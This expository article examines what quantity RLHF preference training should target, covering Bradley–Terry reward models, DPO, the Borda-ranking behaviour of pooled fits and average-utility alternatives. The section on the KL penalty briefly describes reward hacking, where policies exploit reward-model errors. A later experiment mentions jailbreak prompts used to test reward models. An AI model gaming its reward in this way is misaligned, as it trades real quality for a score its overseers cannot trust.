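# What RLHF should estimate: average, subgroup, Pareto-efficient and fairness-constrained preference targets

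## What an estimand is, and why RLHF needs one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers fit a statistical model to many thousands of these choices, then adjust the language model to produce more responses that the fitted model scores highly. The method suits qualities such as tone, tact and helpfulness, which are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers.

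An estimand is the quantity that a statistical analysis should recover. RLHF trains one language model on the choices of people who often disagree about which answer is better. Some want the short version and others want every caveat, but training turns their conflicting choices into a single standard of what counts as good. Which estimand RLHF should have is an open question, and the answer affects whom the finished model serves.

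### Estimand, estimator, estimate

Suppose a town council wants to know how much households in the town spend on food each week. Its estimand is the mean weekly food spending of all those households. To estimate it, the council posts a questionnaire to 500 households picked at random and averages the replies. This procedure is the estimator, and the figure it produces, say 92 pounds, is the estimate. Another 500 questionnaires would give a somewhat different estimate of the same estimand.

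The council's estimand has three parts, each of which it could have chosen differently. The population is households, each with a weight of one. If the council cares about residents instead, a family of six should count six times as much as a person living alone. The variable is money spent on food, and the council has to decide whether that includes restaurant meals. The summary is the mean. If five households spend 40, 50, 60, 70 and 280 pounds, the mean is 100 pounds and the median is 60. Both figures are correct, and a bigger survey would not help the council choose between them, because the difference is not due to sampling error. The council needs the mean if it wants to forecast the takings of a new market, and the median if it wants to know what a household in the middle of the range spends.

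Medical statisticians have turned this habit into a formal procedure. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) explains an international guideline for clinical trials, under which regulators in Europe, the United States and several other countries now require drug applications to state their estimands. A trial's estimand has the same three parts as the council's (the variable is called the endpoint), plus the treatments being compared and a rule for events such as a patient stopping the drug early. One of the paper's examples is a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery, in which some patients enrol and then have their operation cancelled. If the analysis includes these patients, it estimates the effect among everyone who enrolled. Analysts can instead estimate the effect among only the patients who would have surgery under either treatment,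 and so could receive the fluids. The first effect is closer to zero, because the treatment can't affect someone who never has the operation.

Kahan and colleagues advise researchers to fix the estimand first, then choose the study design, data and statistical method. The order matters because choosing a method first also implicitly chooses an estimand. In an asthma trial they discuss, the analysts treated lung measurements as missing once a patient had stopped the drug or taken rescue medication. Combined with the statistical model they used, this meant they were estimating what the drug would do if everyone kept taking it and nobody needed rescue medication. Only a reader who knew how the model worked would notice.

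Other statistical writing makes the same point more generally. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026), a paper on teaching, writes the target as $\Psi(P_0)$, where $P_0$ is the true distribution of the data in the population and $\Psi$ is the rule that extracts the number of interest from it. Someone who knew $P_0$ could compute the answer instead of estimating it, but would still have to choose $\Psi$. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states that a dataset does not determine its own estimand. In sociology, *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) asks researchers to state their target in terms that exist outside any statistical model. This last requirement matters for RLHF because practitioners commonly describe the goal as "the reward", which is a quantity inside a model.

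A well-defined estimand can still be impossible to learn from the available data. If the council's questionnaire asked only whether a household spends more than 75 pounds a week, unlimited replies would give the exact share of households that do, but not the mean, because countless patterns of spending have the same share above 75 pounds and different means. In statistical language, such data identify the share but not the mean. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would look the same to an observer. More data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, so the council would have to ask a different question or add an assumption. This is a concern for RLHF because its data record which of two answers a person chose, but not how much the person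 preferred it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF pipeline in three phases. In the first, engineers take a model trained to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model. Like every later version of the model, it is a policy, which here means a probability distribution over responses. We write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model answers the prompt $x$ with the response $y$.

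In the second phase, the model produces pairs of answers and people choose between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer. Training uses only the prompt, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$.

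To get from winners and losers to scores, engineers need an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a paper of 1952 on paired comparisons. Each response has a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

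Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 into 73%. The probability approaches 100% as the difference grows.

Fitting works by maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each choice that people actually made, and the engineers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they maximise the sum of the logarithms,

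$$\sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

The function $r$, called the reward model, is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. Because it takes the text as input, it can score responses that no person has compared. In the terms of the council's survey, maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model is an estimator. The Bradley–Terry formula has no index for the person who made the choice.

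The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons therefore identify how far apart the scores of two responses to a prompt are, but not the level of either score. Rafailov and colleagues show that the missing level doesn't matter for the rest of the pipeline, because two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt lead to the same best policy.

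In the third phase, engineers train the policy to earn a high score without straying too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the first term is the expected score of the policy's own responses and the second is a penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. The penalty is there because the reward model is a guess, most trustworthy on text like the text that people compared. A policy that chases the score without restraint tends to find its errors. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overlong answers that score well with the reward model and badly with people, a failure that goes by the name of reward hacking.

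This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the score. Suppose that the reference model gives two responses equal probability and that their scores differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and the other response all but disappears. A modest preference in the data can thus turn into a near-monopoly in the model's behaviour, which is one reason to care whose preference it was.

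Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this solution. They turn the formula round, so that it expresses the score through the policy: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels as soon as one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, and engineers can fit the policy to the comparisons in one step:

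$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}\right).$$

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. In experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the longer pipeline that uses both.

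The two routes can give different results when data are scarce or when the policy is too limited to represent what people want, and Liu and colleagues review theory on when each performs better. But the difference matters little for the choice of estimand. DPO is a second estimator that fits the same assumption to the same comparisons, also without regard to who made them, so it leaves open what the target should be.

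### What human comparisons still do in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several kinds of feedback used in post-training, the work that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For mathematics and code, developers often use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and scores it one if it is right and zero if it is wrong. For other tasks they use AI feedback, where a language model replaces the human judge. In Constitutional AI, the best-known version, a model critiques its answers against written principles and revises them, and an AI evaluator then picks the better of two candidates.

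Human judges still play a part in training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution. It also mentions paid workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Reward models are still used because many requests have no answer that a program could check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training mixtures, including some in which a verifier scores mathematics and a reward model scores open-ended conversation, with the reward model's scores divided by 20 to bring the two scales closer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published post-training recipe, keeps an RLHF stage for open-ended quality but collects no new human labels for it. That stage takes its prompts from a well-known dataset of human comparisons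 but does not use the choices people made in it. An existing public reward model does all the scoring.

That last arrangement makes the question of the estimand easier to overlook, and I would not say easier to escape.

A team that uses someone else's reward model also adopts whatever summary of people's preferences was built into it. Teams that rely on an AI judge still have to ask whose judgment the AI approximates.

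### When people agree, and when they do not

The utility $u_i(y)$ measures how much person $i$ values response $y$. It is on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a difference of 1 again means a 73% chance that the person chooses the better response. Suppose first that everybody has the same utilities. Then the mean utility across people equals the median, the minimum and the mean for any subgroup, however people are weighted. A policy that is best for one person is best for everyone, and if any policy can guarantee everyone a given minimum utility, the best policy does too. An engineer can then safely refer to "human preferences" without specifying whose.

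Liu and colleagues point out that the preference model in standard RLHF treats all annotators as sharing one underlying preference mechanism, although real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

Suppose two people compare the same pair of responses, and one has a utility difference of +1 while the other has −1. The mean difference is 0, which suggests indifference, but neither person is indifferent. We could side with the first person, side with the second, or look for a third response acceptable to both. Measuring these two people further would not show which option is correct, just as collecting more questionnaires would not show whether to use the mean or the median.

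Labels can conflict even when everyone has the same preferences. If everyone's utility for the first response is 1 higher than for the second, they will still choose the second about 27% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, which treats choices as noisy. The same split would appear if 73% of people always chose the first response and 27% always chose the second. A reward model fitted to either set of choices gives the same score difference of 1, although nobody in the second case has a utility difference of 1.

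If nobody chooses how to handle disagreement between people, the default is a pooled fit, which fits one reward model or policy to everybody's comparisons without regard to who made them. A pooled fit does not in general recover even the average of people's utilities. The annotators may also differ from the people who will use the model.

In their discussion of open problems, Liu and colleagues note that collapsing preferences into one reward signal can systematically favour majority groups or dominant value systems. They frame this as a question about estimands and ask whether RLHF should target average preferences, subgroup-specific preferences, Pareto-efficient compromises or explicitly fairness-constrained objectives, but they leave the question open.

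Average preferences, read as average utility, are the mean utility over the whole reference population (the people, with their weights, over whom someone defines the target). Subgroup-specific preferences restrict the population to one group, such as vegetarians or the users in one country, so there may be as many targets as groups. A policy is Pareto-efficient when no other available policy is better for someone and worse for nobody. Many policies usually pass that test, so Pareto efficiency gives a set of acceptable policies, and choosing one requires a further rule. A fairness-constrained objective keeps a summary such as the mean but admits only policies that meet a condition, such as a minimum utility for every group.

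Earlier in the survey, Liu and colleagues give a slightly different list, which includes a personalised utility and a "robust aggregate" as well as the average and the subgroup. A personalised utility is a subgroup target for a subgroup of one person. They also ask when sparse, noisy and conflicting comparisons could identify any of these targets. Even if a target is attractive in principle, the available data may not identify it.

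### A dinner recipe for people who disagree

An invented case makes the candidates easier to compare. A user asks an assistant for a dinner recipe, and the assistant has four possible responses. Its users are 70% meat-eaters and 30% strict vegetarians, and it cannot tell which group this user belongs to. Everyone within a group has the same utilities.

| Response | Utility to meat-eaters (70%) | Utility to vegetarians (30%) |
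|---|---:|---:|
| A: a meat stew | 3 | −4 |
| B: a dish with optional meat | 2 | 0 |
| C: a plain salad | 1 | 1 |
| D: a rich vegetarian dish | 0 | 3 |

Differences within a column determine how often a group picks one dish over another. For meat-eaters, the difference between the stew and the optional-meat dish is 1, so they pick the stew 73% of the time. They pick it 88% of the time over the salad, where the difference is 2, and 95% of the time over the rich vegetarian dish, where the difference is 3. Vegetarians pick the salad over the optional-meat dish 73% of the time. Their difference between D and A is 7, so they would pick the stew about once in 1,100 comparisons. The two groups rank the four dishes in opposite orders.

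Adding 10 to every number in the vegetarian column would not change any vegetarian's choice, so no amount of comparison data could show that a vegetarian with a salad is exactly as well off as a meat-eater with a salad. The example assumes that a utility of 1 means the same for both groups. Only some targets depend on that assumption.

The policy may choose between responses at random. If it offers the stew half the time and the rich vegetarian dish the other half, meat-eaters get an expected utility of 1.5 and vegetarians get −0.5. The example leaves out the penalty for departing from the reference model, so only the utilities count. The table gives everyone's utilities in full, so there is no sampling error and nothing left to estimate. The assistant still needs a rule for weighing meat-eaters' utilities against vegetarians' before it can suggest a dinner.

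## What pooled comparisons estimate when people disagree

Training can go ahead without anyone supplying such a rule. As the data grow, the scores from a pooled fit converge to fixed values, and these values are the estimand of standard RLHF. As in the asthma trial, the method determines the estimand without anyone choosing it.

When people agree, this estimand is the one we want. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that fitting a reward model minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the annotator's choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over the pairs the annotator compares. If the annotator chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the minimum is zero and the fitted scores equal the annotator's utilities, up to a constant. The paper also warns that the method could have trouble when annotators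 hold diverse views.

### Why no single set of scores fits a divided population

In a Bradley–Terry model, score differences add. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 2 above D, then A scores 3 above D, and these differences determine the choice probabilities for all three pairs. In the recipe example, the meat-eaters' choices and the vegetarians' choices each satisfy this rule, but the pooled choices do not.

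Suppose that the annotators have the same 70–30 mix as the users and that a random annotator makes each comparison. Meat-eaters pick the stew over the optional-meat dish 73.1% of the time and vegetarians do so 1.8% of the time, so the pooled chance that A beats B is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517. The same calculation for the other pairs gives this table, where each row shows how often a dish wins:

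| Dish | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: meat stew | – | 0.517 | 0.619 | 0.667 | 0.60 |
| B: optional meat | 0.483 | – | 0.592 | 0.631 | 0.57 |
| C: plain salad | 0.381 | 0.408 | – | 0.548 | 0.45 |
| D: rich vegetarian dish | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.452 | – | 0.38 |

A win probability $p$ corresponds to a score difference of $\log(p/(1-p))$. From the win rates in the table, A is 0.07 above B, and B is 0.54 above D. In a single set of scores, A would therefore be about 0.6 above D, which corresponds to a win rate of 64.7%. A's actual win rate against D is 66.7%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.69.

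The mismatch is small here, but no amount of data will remove it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry populations need not itself be Bradley–Terry. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) tests for this by adding up the implied score differences around a loop of any three responses, from the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first. If each response has a single score, the sum is always zero. In the paper's example, each response beats the next with probability 2/3, so each step contributes $\log 2$ and the sum is about 2.1. Three equally large camps with firm preferences could produce this pattern if their rankings were A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B.

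A more powerful reward model does not solve the problem. Dong and colleagues split the model's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts choices than the true pooled probabilities would, into two parts. The first arises when the model's internal representation treats responses as identical even though people can tell them apart, and a richer representation reduces it. The second arises from forcing the choices into a single set of scores. A richer representation can increase this part because it exposes more comparisons that no single set of scores can fit together. In experiments with synthetic data and three real preference datasets, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size.

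So maximum likelihood converges instead to the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the pooled choices. We still need to determine how that model ranks the responses.

### The pooled fit ranks responses by Borda score

The Borda score of a response, shown in the last column of the table above, is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival they outrank. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores.

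The proof takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt, and suppose that the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a sampling distribution $D$. Write $\bar p(y,y')$ for the chance that a random annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood chooses the scores $r$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim D}\Big[\bar p(y,y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+\bar p(y',y)\log\sigma\big(r(y')-r(y)\big)\Big].$$

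At the maximum, a small change in any one score makes no difference. Differentiating with respect to $r(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\bar p(y,y')\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side is the win rate the fitted model predicts for $y$ against a random alternative. This win rate depends on $y$ only through the score $r(y)$ and increases with it. So a response with a higher Borda score than another must also have a higher fitted score.

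The argument assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. The argument determines the order of the scores but not their exact values, which have no simple formula.

If annotators see every pair of the four dishes equally often, solving the equations numerically with the rich vegetarian dish (D) set at 0 gives scores of about 0.67 for the stew, 0.57 for the optional-meat dish and 0.19 for the salad. The fitted model's predictions for individual pairs are slightly wrong. It predicts that the stew beats the optional-meat dish 52.5% of the time and the rich vegetarian dish 66.1% of the time, but the true figures are 51.7% and 66.7%. These errors cancel across the stew's three rivals, so its predicted average win rate is correct.

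The pooled fit therefore scores A highest. With no penalty for moving away from the reference model, a policy trained on these scores serves everyone the meat stew, which gives the vegetarians a utility of −4. The stew's mean utility across all users is 0.9, compared with 1.4 for the optional-meat dish.

Skipping the reward model does not avoid this result, which Shirali and colleagues extend to DPO. The same derivation applies, with DPO's log-ratio of probabilities in place of the score. The ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's follows the Borda order, but a response that the reference model almost never gives can have the highest ratio and still be rare.

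### Firm preferences count for less

The stew wins because each person can move a win rate only so far. Relative to an even split between A and B, the meat-eaters' mild preference of 1 raises the stew's win rate by 0.162, and the vegetarians' strong preference of 4 in the other direction lowers it by 0.145. If the vegetarians disliked the stew so much that their difference was 400, they would lower the win rate by only 0.150, and the stew would still win.

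*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 and 30% prefer the other by $M$. As $M$ grows, the average harm from choosing the majority's option grows without limit, but the pooled fit still ranks that option higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues express the limit in terms of percentiles. A response's Borda score is the share of alternatives it beats for each person, averaged over people. That share cannot exceed 100%, however much somebody wants the response. In their example, an assistant for college applicants is trained mostly on feedback from students from high-income families, who slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the low-income minority, but the assistant learns from the pooled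 fit to leave it out.

For a special case, Aouad and colleagues work out how much influence each person has. They describe each response by a list of numerical features and give person $i$ a utility vector $\theta_i$, which records how much that person values each feature. A person's difference in utility between two responses is then $X^\top\theta_i$, where $X$ is the difference between the responses' features. The condition for maximum likelihood becomes

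$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top\hat\theta)\,X\big]=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathbb{E}_i[\sigma(X^\top\theta_i)]\,X\big].$$

If $X$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, a standard identity (Stein's lemma) turns each side into an average slope of the logistic function multiplied by a utility vector. After cancelling what the two sides share,

$$\hat\theta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_i\big[w_i\,\theta_i\big],\qquad w_i=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X^\top\theta_i)\big].$$

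The fit is a weighted mean of people's utility vectors, in which a person's weight increases with the slope $\sigma'$. This slope equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the person picks the first response. It is 0.25 for someone who picks each response half the time, 0.20 for someone who picks the same response 73% of the time and 0.02 at 98%. People with firm preferences therefore get less weight than people who choose unpredictably, even if their preferences are firm because they know the subject well.

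Aouad and colleagues add that in the limit the fit ignores the people who care most. I think this overstates their result. For people with very firm preferences, $w_i$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of $\theta_i$, so the product $w_i\theta_i$ levels off instead of vanishing. Such a person still moves the fit toward their own preferences, roughly as one voter would, but can't gain more influence by caring more.

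Whether that is a fault depends on what the firm preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and limiting each person's influence guards against that danger. The Pell Grant case illustrates the drawback of the same limit.

### Answering as a random annotator would

A third interpretation makes the pooled fit sound fairer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a deployed model that does the same kind of task as the annotators. Given a prompt and two candidate responses, the model picks one at random, with the probabilities the fit predicts. They measure each person's welfare as the utility gained compared with choosing by coin toss.

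According to their Proposition 4, this model has the same effect on every person's welfare as a much simpler procedure, which draws a random person for each query from those who label such queries and gives the response that person picks. The result requires queries to have the same distribution in deployment as in training, and assumes utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. It again follows from the maximum-likelihood condition, which forces the fitted probabilities to match the annotators' choices on average in every direction that affects anyone's welfare.

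The recipe example meets both conditions if the deployed assistant has to choose one dish from a random pair of the four. Compared with a coin toss, meat-eaters gain 0.19 per query on average and vegetarians lose 0.40. These averages are the same whether the assistant uses the fitted probabilities or copies a random annotator, although the two procedures differ slightly on individual pairs.

Under this arrangement, vegetarians get their way on only about three in ten of the queries where the two groups clearly disagree. They get their way on none of them if the trained model always gives the highest-scoring response instead of randomising. RLHF with a small $\beta$ nearly does this, which is why the same fit gives everybody the stew. The condition on queries is also hard to meet, because training is meant to move a model towards responses that its earlier versions seldom gave. Wojtowicz and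 colleagues acknowledge that the query distribution may not be known in practice.

Whether the model randomises also affects the annotators' incentives. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if annotators choose without noise, the random-annotator procedure gives nobody a reason to lie, because the annotator who gets to decide does best by picking what they want. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that under Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

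Suppose the vegetarians in the recipe example always claim to prefer the optional-meat dish to the salad and to the rich vegetarian dish, although they like both of those better. The optional-meat dish's Borda score rises from 0.57 to 0.74 while the stew's stays at 0.60, so an assistant that always gives the top-scoring response switches from the stew to the optional-meat dish. By lying, the vegetarians raise their utility from −4 to 0.

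### The ranking depends on which responses people compare

The Borda score includes the sampling distribution $D$, so the pooled fit depends on which alternatives the engineers showed people. More data would not remove this dependence, because changing $D$ changes the estimand.

Shirali and colleagues demonstrate this with two equally common types of people and three responses. The first type values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the second type at 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses make up equal shares of the sample. The pooled fit ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sample, but reverses that order when the third makes up 4%.

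The flip happens because the first response beats the third more often than the second does, 57.5% of the time against 52.0%. In a direct comparison, the second beats the first 50.2% to 49.8%. The more often the third response appears, the more the first response's advantage against it counts. Nobody's opinion of the first two changes, and their average utilities remain 4.5 and 5 whatever the engineers sample.

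Some rankings are less fragile. In the recipe example, the stew ranks above the optional-meat dish however the four dishes are weighted, because it wins their direct comparison and has a higher win rate than the optional-meat dish against each of the other two.

Shirali and colleagues give another example, about the length of summaries. One third of people strongly prefer long summaries, valuing long, medium and short ones at 4, 1 and 0. Another third have the reverse preference, at 0, 1 and 4. The last third slightly prefer medium ones, at 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries both have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. Medium summaries nevertheless rank first in the pooled fit, so DPO would favour them even though no group strongly prefers them. They beat each of the others about 50.3% of the time, because two thirds of people mildly prefer them in each comparison, and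 each remaining person's strong opposition counts for little more than one person's mild support.

In their example from real data, Shirali and colleagues use a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next vehicle purchase. They treat the four possible answers, from very likely to not at all likely, as if they were model responses. They divide people into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and those who named neither party or refused to say (7%), and infer each group's utilities from how often its members chose each answer.

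If every answer is equally likely to be the alternative, the Borda ranking puts the third answer, the one just before "not at all likely", first, even though each group ranks it only second or third. Average utility puts "not at all likely" first. Moving a fifth of the sampling weight from some answers to others can change the Borda winner.

I would not conclude much about cars or chatbots from this. The respondents reported their own plans rather than judging what an assistant should tell people, and the researchers chose the question to illustrate the discrepancy.

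Their wider count, which covers 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, is more informative. Changing how often each alternative is sampled could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136. In half of those 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough to change the ranking.

### When the pooled fit does no harm

If everyone ranks the responses in the same order, the pooled fit recovers that order, even if some people care much more than others. When everybody prefers one response to another, the preferred response has a higher win rate against any alternative, so it also has a higher Borda score.

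People can disagree about the order of responses without distorting the pooled ranking if their disagreement resembles random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider how much each person's utility for a response deviates from the population average. If these deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, then under a mild further condition the pooled fit ranks responses by average utility. The recipe example violates both assumptions. The two groups are 7 apart on the stew and level on the salad, so the distributions differ, and people who hate the stew reliably love the rich vegetarian dish, so the deviations are not independent. Disagreement that is merely symmetric around the average does not guarantee a ranking by average utility, and Aouad and colleagues propose a different procedure, the sign estimator, for that case.

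Pooling is also fairly safe when differences in utility are small. Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line, with $\sigma(z)\approx \tfrac12+\tfrac{z}{4}$, so averaging people's choice probabilities is nearly the same as averaging their utilities. Dividing every number in the recipe table by 10 lowers the stew's win rate against the optional-meat dish from 0.517 to 0.488, and the pooled fit then picks the optional-meat dish, which has the highest average utility. The groups still disagree in the same pattern, but not strongly enough to reach the limit on each person's influence.

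In the Pew surveys, the Borda ranking and the ranking by average utility agreed on most questions. Shirali and colleagues suggest that this may be because the political groups often gave similar answers. They also ran a test with the language model Llama-3-8B, using a public dataset of chatbot responses that they relabelled to simulate three types of people, who liked long, short and mid-length text. A reward model trained on the pooled labels ordered 89.6% of the test pairs the same way as average utility, compared with 67.4% for DPO. In theory, both methods produce the same ranking in the limit, so the gap must come from something other than the choice of estimand, such as limited data or imperfect training.

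Pooling did more visible damage in an experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which used data from annotators given conflicting instructions. Half of the pairs were judged by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the whole dataset, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both. A developer might accept some loss of safety in exchange for helpfulness, but here pooling the data determined the tradeoff.

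It is hard to tell from the pooled data alone whether a dataset is one of the safe ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a range of possible utilities to each response instead of a single score. In one version of this method, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data. The method therefore detected the conflict when the two separate datasets were available for comparison. But the variation it leaves unexplained includes ordinary noise as well as disagreement, and it can separate the two only by assuming a shape for the distribution of utilities. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about who made which choice, no estimator of the usual kind can reliably recover how much people's utility differences vary.

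## Average utility as the target

The pooled fit ranks the meat stew first, although the optional-meat dish gives people more utility on average. Calling this a mistake assumes that average utility is the right target. Shirali and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both argue for that target.

Suppose person $i$ in the reference population has weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to one. The average utilities of a response $y$ and of a policy $\pi$ are

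$$\bar u(y)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(y),\qquad \bar u(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\bar u(y).$$

In the recipe example, the optional-meat dish (B) has an average utility of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. The salad (C) has 1.0, and the stew (A) and the rich vegetarian dish (D) have 0.9 each. A mix of dishes can't have a higher average than the best dish in it, so without a penalty for leaving the reference model, the best policy always serves B. With the penalty, the usual solution applies, with average utility in place of the reward. If the reference model gives the four dishes equal probability, the best policy serves B 35% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 97% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

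Majority rule picks the stew, because seven people in ten prefer it to the optional-meat dish. Each of those seven gains 1 from the stew, but the other three lose 4 each. Averaged over all ten people, the gain is 0.7 and the loss is 1.2, so the optional-meat dish has the higher average utility by 0.5.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many prominent deployments, developers reduce people's votes on each pair of responses to the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The fitted model then ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. The stew wins all three of its contests, so it ranks first under both Copeland and Borda.

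Halpern and colleagues also describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to, but this is at most a tendency. In the example, the stew has the highest Borda score even though the vegetarians object to it more strongly than anyone objects to anything else.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

Alignment researchers often justify adding up utilities with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recounts. The theorem concerns lotteries, which give each outcome a stated probability, and a planner who must rank them on everyone's behalf. It has three premises:

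1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. This requires the person to satisfy certain axioms, including independence: if someone is indifferent between two options, they are also indifferent between either option and a coin toss that decides between them.
2. The planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. This is a Pareto condition.

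It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant:

$$U(y)=c+\sum_i a_i\,u_i(y).$$

In the recipe example, the salad gives both groups a utility of 1. A lottery with a 20% chance of the stew, a 20% chance of the optional-meat dish and a 60% chance of the rich vegetarian dish also gives both groups an expected utility of 1. Everyone is indifferent between the salad and this lottery, so by the third premise the planner must be too. In general, the third premise makes the planner's value for a lottery depend only on people's expected utilities. By the first two premises, both that value and the expected utilities are linear in the probabilities, so the planner's value must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities.

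The second premise is open to a moral objection. Suppose a developer thinks B and D equally good because each leaves one group with a utility of 0. An expected-utility planner who agrees can't prefer a coin toss between them to either one, but the developer may, because the toss gives each group a chance of a dish it likes.

The first premise raises a measurement problem. Bradley–Terry utilities come from choices between fixed responses and measure how reliably a person picks one over the other, whereas Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles. According to the table, vegetarians should be indifferent between a salad and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of D and a two-in-three chance of B, but nobody offered them that choice. Their utilities for gambles could rank the dishes in the same order with quite different gaps between them.

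*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also points out that the theorem requires everyone to share the same beliefs. This requirement causes no problem when the only uncertainty is which dish a randomising assistant will serve. But two people who ask about medical treatment may want the same outcome and disagree about which treatment achieves it, so their utilities for the answers reflect beliefs as well as values. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds the condition that the number of outcomes be finite, which a language model with a limit on answer length meets.

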